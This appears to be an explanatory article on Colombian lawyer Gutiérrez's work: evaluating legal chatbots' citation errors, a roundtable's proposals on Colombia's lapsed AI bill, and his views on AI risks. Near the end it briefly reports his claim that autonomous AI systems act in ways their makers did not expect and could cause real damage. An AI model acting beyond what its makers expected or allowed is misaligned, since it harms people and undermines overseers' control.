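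The automatic judge was also stricter than people. In a sample that a legal expert scored with help from two students, the automatic judge rated 8.8% of answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the humans rated 41.8% useful. Both ranked the models in almost the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute scores. The humans also checked each cited norm and agreed with the automatic judge in 91% of cases about whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation.

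The citation results matter most for Gutiérrez's advice. Nearly all the faulty citations were to real norms, so a judge who only confirmed that a law exists would miss them. The judge has to read the law and see whether it supports the claim, even when the chatbot's answer is confident and relevant. A second chatbot may repeat the first one's mistake. Even with GPT-5.4, about one citation in ten was wrong, and a judge could not tell which one from the text alone. Checking every citation takes time, and Gutiérrez has not measured whether judges would still save any, as Padilla hoped.

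## How does he think AI should be regulated, and how does he see its larger risks?

Gutiérrez thinks the law should base the duties of a company or public body on how risky its AI system is and on its role in building or using the system. He made this case in comments on a Colombian AI bill that lapsed in June 2026 without a vote. He also helps run a roundtable whose members asked Congress for more, including a new independent AI authority. He is less specific about larger risks. In September 2026 he warned that AI systems were behaving in ways their makers did not expect and could cause real harm, but he did not go as far as predicting human extinction.

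### The roundtable with Sandra Ortiz

Gutiérrez coordinates the multi-stakeholder roundtable with Sandra Milena Ortiz Laverde, who directs the department of law, communications and information technology at the Universidad Externado. It first met on 6 October 2023, with 35 participants. By March 2026 it had held twelve sessions with more than 500 people, according to its own collective submission to Congress, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva de la Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor* (2026). The participants come from government, the courts, technology companies, law firms, trade associations, copyright management organisations, civil society, unions and universities.

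Most of the roundtable's sessions have had a single theme, such as the courts, elections or jobs. One dealt with CONPES 4144, Colombia's 2025 national AI policy, under which many institutions and groups are meant to share in governing AI. The roundtable follows the Chatham House rule, so participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it. For its first two years, its main product was a written report on each session.

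On 29 October 2025 it held its first meeting devoted solely to drafting proposals for Congress. More than 200 people registered for the online session, 135 were present at the start and 35 stayed to the end. Participants talked for about an hour and a half in eight groups, most of which took one chapter of the government's AI bill. Each group's spokesperson then had five minutes to report back. Members could send in further proposals until 19 March 2026.

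Gutiérrez compiled the results and marked each proposal as either a working group's consensus or an individual's view. The roundtable as a whole did not vote. He disclosed that he had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help sort the contributions by article, much as he asks judges to disclose when they use such tools. He and Ortiz signed the cover letter on 26 March 2026 as coordinators, so neither necessarily supports every proposal.

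### The government's bill

The submission concerned Senate bill 043 of 2025, numbered 324 in the House. Colombia's science ministry, Minciencias, had merged more than thirteen earlier initiatives into it. The ministry's *ABC del Proyecto de Ley* (2025) presents the bill as a way to enable ethical, responsible, competitive and innovative adoption of AI.

Like the European Union's AI Act, the bill sorted systems by how much harm they could do. It would have banned, with few exceptions, systems that manipulate people without their knowledge and systems that score citizens' behaviour, according to Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos*. It would have allowed real-time facial recognition in public places only with a judge's permission and only in urgent cases, such as a search for a missing person.

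Systems that select job candidates, allocate state subsidies or estimate whether an offender will reoffend would have counted as high-risk and faced strict supervision. The main duty for a translation tool or a customer-service chatbot would have been to tell people they were dealing with AI. The science ministry would have led the authority enforcing these rules.

### What the working groups recommended

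The most widely shared proposal was to make a body other than the science ministry the national AI authority. Members of several groups argued that a ministry that promotes innovation would have a conflict of interest if it also regulated the risks. They thought it lacked the specialist staff, laboratories and budget for the job, and that a change of government could disrupt its work. The governance group added that putting one ministry in charge did not fit the shared governance in CONPES 4144.

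The members wanted a new, autonomous body with technical expertise. The governance group suggested that an existing regulator, such as the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce, could enforce the law and impose penalties while the new body monitored systems and tried to prevent harm. One professor estimated that an agency would cost 14 billion pesos a year.

The group on risk proposed a hybrid model in which developers, providers and users would have to manage the risks of their systems, and the law would contain an exhaustive list of banned practices. The group worried most that the bill left terms such as "critical risk" so vague that officials could decide what they meant. The group used the European law as a reference but did not want to copy it. Its members disagreed on whether risk management should be compulsory from the start.

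On 3 December 2025, five weeks after the session, Senator Pedro Hernando Flórez and Representative Gerson Montaño filed their report recommending the bill for its first debate. The Gaceta del Congreso published it on 12 December as *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025). Flórez and Montaño left the articles on the authority and on risk categories unchanged. The table compares their text with other proposals that a working group agreed on.

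| Subject | The group's proposal | Its reason | Text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cover possible effects as well as actual ones, and foreign systems whose output reaches Colombia | Colombia mostly uses AI that others build, and new kinds of harm may appear | Unchanged |
| Consumers | A right to human review and a clear explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them | The bill promoted innovation more than it protected other people's rights | Not added |
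| Governance principles | Apply them to private companies too | Banks and insurers also develop AI | Public sector only |
| Copyright | Require developers to keep traceable records of the material they use where rights or the public interest demand it | If the authority merely "may" require this, it could always stay optional | Unchanged |
| Fines | Scale them to the offender's income | A fixed cap may not deter a large company | Cap of 3,000 monthly minimum wages kept |
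| Missing subjects | Add chapters on gender equality and mental health, and articles on elections | The bill did not cover them | Not added |
| Timing | Phase in the rules over one to three years, starting with high-risk systems | Organisations need time to adapt | Not added |

Copyright management organisations took part in the session, which may partly explain why the copyright group sided so firmly with rights holders. Other members had not settled whether the cap on fines was too low.

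Other groups, which dealt with oversight and jobs, asked for a compulsory register of software that contains AI, regular bias audits, and public incident reports. The oversight group called Systems of Public Algorithms a useful first source for the register. Employers who used AI to replace workers or substantially change their jobs would have to assess the effects beforehand and offer retraining or another post. One participant wanted a minimum share of human workers in companies that adopt AI, but most thought this too intrusive.

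The December text did match the roundtable on a few points. Flórez and Montaño distinguished between developers, providers, implementers and users, as some members had wanted. They also replaced "dominated positions" with the correct legal term, "dominant position". Gutiérrez had told the session that he had never heard the first expression, despite working in competition law since 2003. The October discussion might have prompted these changes, but the submission could not have, because it reached Congress almost four months after their report.

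One member objected that the bill already tried to cover ethics, employment, education, sustainability and competitiveness without setting priorities. The longer list of proposals would have made that problem worse by adding whole new subjects.

### What Gutiérrez argued himself

Gutiérrez's own amendments were narrower, and several would have made the law easier to comply with. One group wanted to call all the people and organisations covered by the law "responsible for AI". He preferred "obligated party", because the first label suggests that everyone in the supply chain is equally responsible, when some have little control over how a system works. A bank that buys a fraud-detection tool, for example, may have had no part in designing or training it. Gutiérrez wanted each party's responsibility to depend on what it did.

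His other main concern was impact assessment. He argued that the bill's Spanish term, *evaluación de impacto*, properly means a study of what a policy has already caused, but the bill used it for forecasts of what a system might do. He suggested *análisis de impacto* instead, with a definition that includes good effects as well as bad ones. More importantly, one article required these assessments for every AI system, which Gutiérrez thought would create disproportionate paperwork. He proposed requiring them only for high-risk systems.

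He also proposed that organisations update an analysis after a substantial change to the system, but not necessarily every year. A change would be substantial if it created a new risk or made a known one more likely or more serious. Under his proposal, a developer or provider could carry out the analysis if the organisation deploying the system agreed, since the maker knows the system first-hand. But a company assessing its own product has a reason to play down the risks. A guest speaker had warned the roundtable in 2024 about letting companies classify their own systems' risk.

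### The case against broad rules

The strongest objection to the bill was that it would burden a young industry. The Colombian foundation Fedecolombia made this argument against broad rules in a 2024 paper, adding that the industry had few reported incidents. Lozano (2026) reported in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* that Colombia's technology trade association later asked Congress to shelve the bill. The association argued that 91.8% of the country's companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4% of those use AI.

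Both sides could cite that last figure. If so few small companies use AI, few would have had to comply right away, but the cost of compliance might have discouraged the rest from starting. The burden would also have depended on the bill's details, since requiring an impact assessment for every system is far more demanding than placing light duties on ordinary chatbots.

The roundtable's members had already accepted part of this argument. They warned that excessive restrictions could discourage investment, and cited Colombia's anti-money-laundering rules as a risk-management system that works but is too complex. For that reason, some of them wanted risk management to stay voluntary at first. Gutiérrez's proposal to limit impact assessments to high-risk systems would have removed one of the bill's heaviest duties for other systems.

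Neither he nor the roundtable replied directly to the point that there have been few incidents, but their other work gives reason to doubt it. One participant said the bill had no system for reporting incidents and proposed a 72-hour deadline for reports. Gutiérrez's databases contain no public information on results for most of the active Colombian systems. A low count is weak evidence of safety when nobody has to report incidents, but it isn't evidence of widespread harm either, so the case for strict rules still needs better data.

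### How the bill ended

President Gustavo Petro had asked Congress in September 2025 to treat the bill as urgent. A joint working group of senators and representatives met at least three times, but the bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 before either chamber had voted on it. An ordinary bill carries over into the next legislative year only if it has passed its first debate in one of the chambers, according to Universidad Externado's *Boletin Informativo LexTIC No.1* (2025). A general AI bill modelled more closely on the European law had lapsed about a year earlier.

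New bills soon followed. The lawyer Adolfo Gómez told Semana in *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) that bill 025 of 2026 repeats most of the old text, with some changes to its principles on local knowledge and free competition. The bill has to go through every debate from the beginning. Another lawyer, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, expected that the new government of President Abelardo de la Espriella would not support the bill as it stands, because rules of this kind could harm the sector.

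In early October, when Colombia still had no general AI law, Lozano described two new bills in progress, one in each chamber. If the new text keeps the old article on the national authority, the roundtable's main objection also applies to it.

### Extinction and other large risks

On 10 September 2026 the Universidad de los Andes publicised Gutiérrez's interview with Noticias RCN, a Colombian television news programme, under the title *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial extinguir a la humanidad?* The resignation of an Anthropic engineer, apparently Jacob Coxon, prompted the interview. Cely (2026) reported in *La IA nos va a matar a todos* that Coxon had left because he feared AI would get out of control, and that he had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of not caring about regulating their systems.

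In the passage the university quoted, Gutiérrez described AI as machines with some autonomy to pursue goals that people or organisations set. He said these machines now have so much autonomy, and access to the resources to use it, that they behave in ways companies did not expect. He added that some of their actions could cause damage in the real world.

This claim is about current systems, and specifically about how freely they act and what they can access, both of which their makers can limit. A program that can send emails or move money can do more damage than one that only drafts text. In the quoted passage, Gutiérrez did not predict extinction or estimate its likelihood, and he neither endorsed nor dismissed Coxon's fears.

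In July 2026 he also spoke on Noticias Caracol about a more everyday danger, explaining how criminals use AI to make impersonations convincing and how people can protect themselves, as the university reported in *Experto advierte cómo evitar estafas con inteligencia artificial y clonación de voz*.
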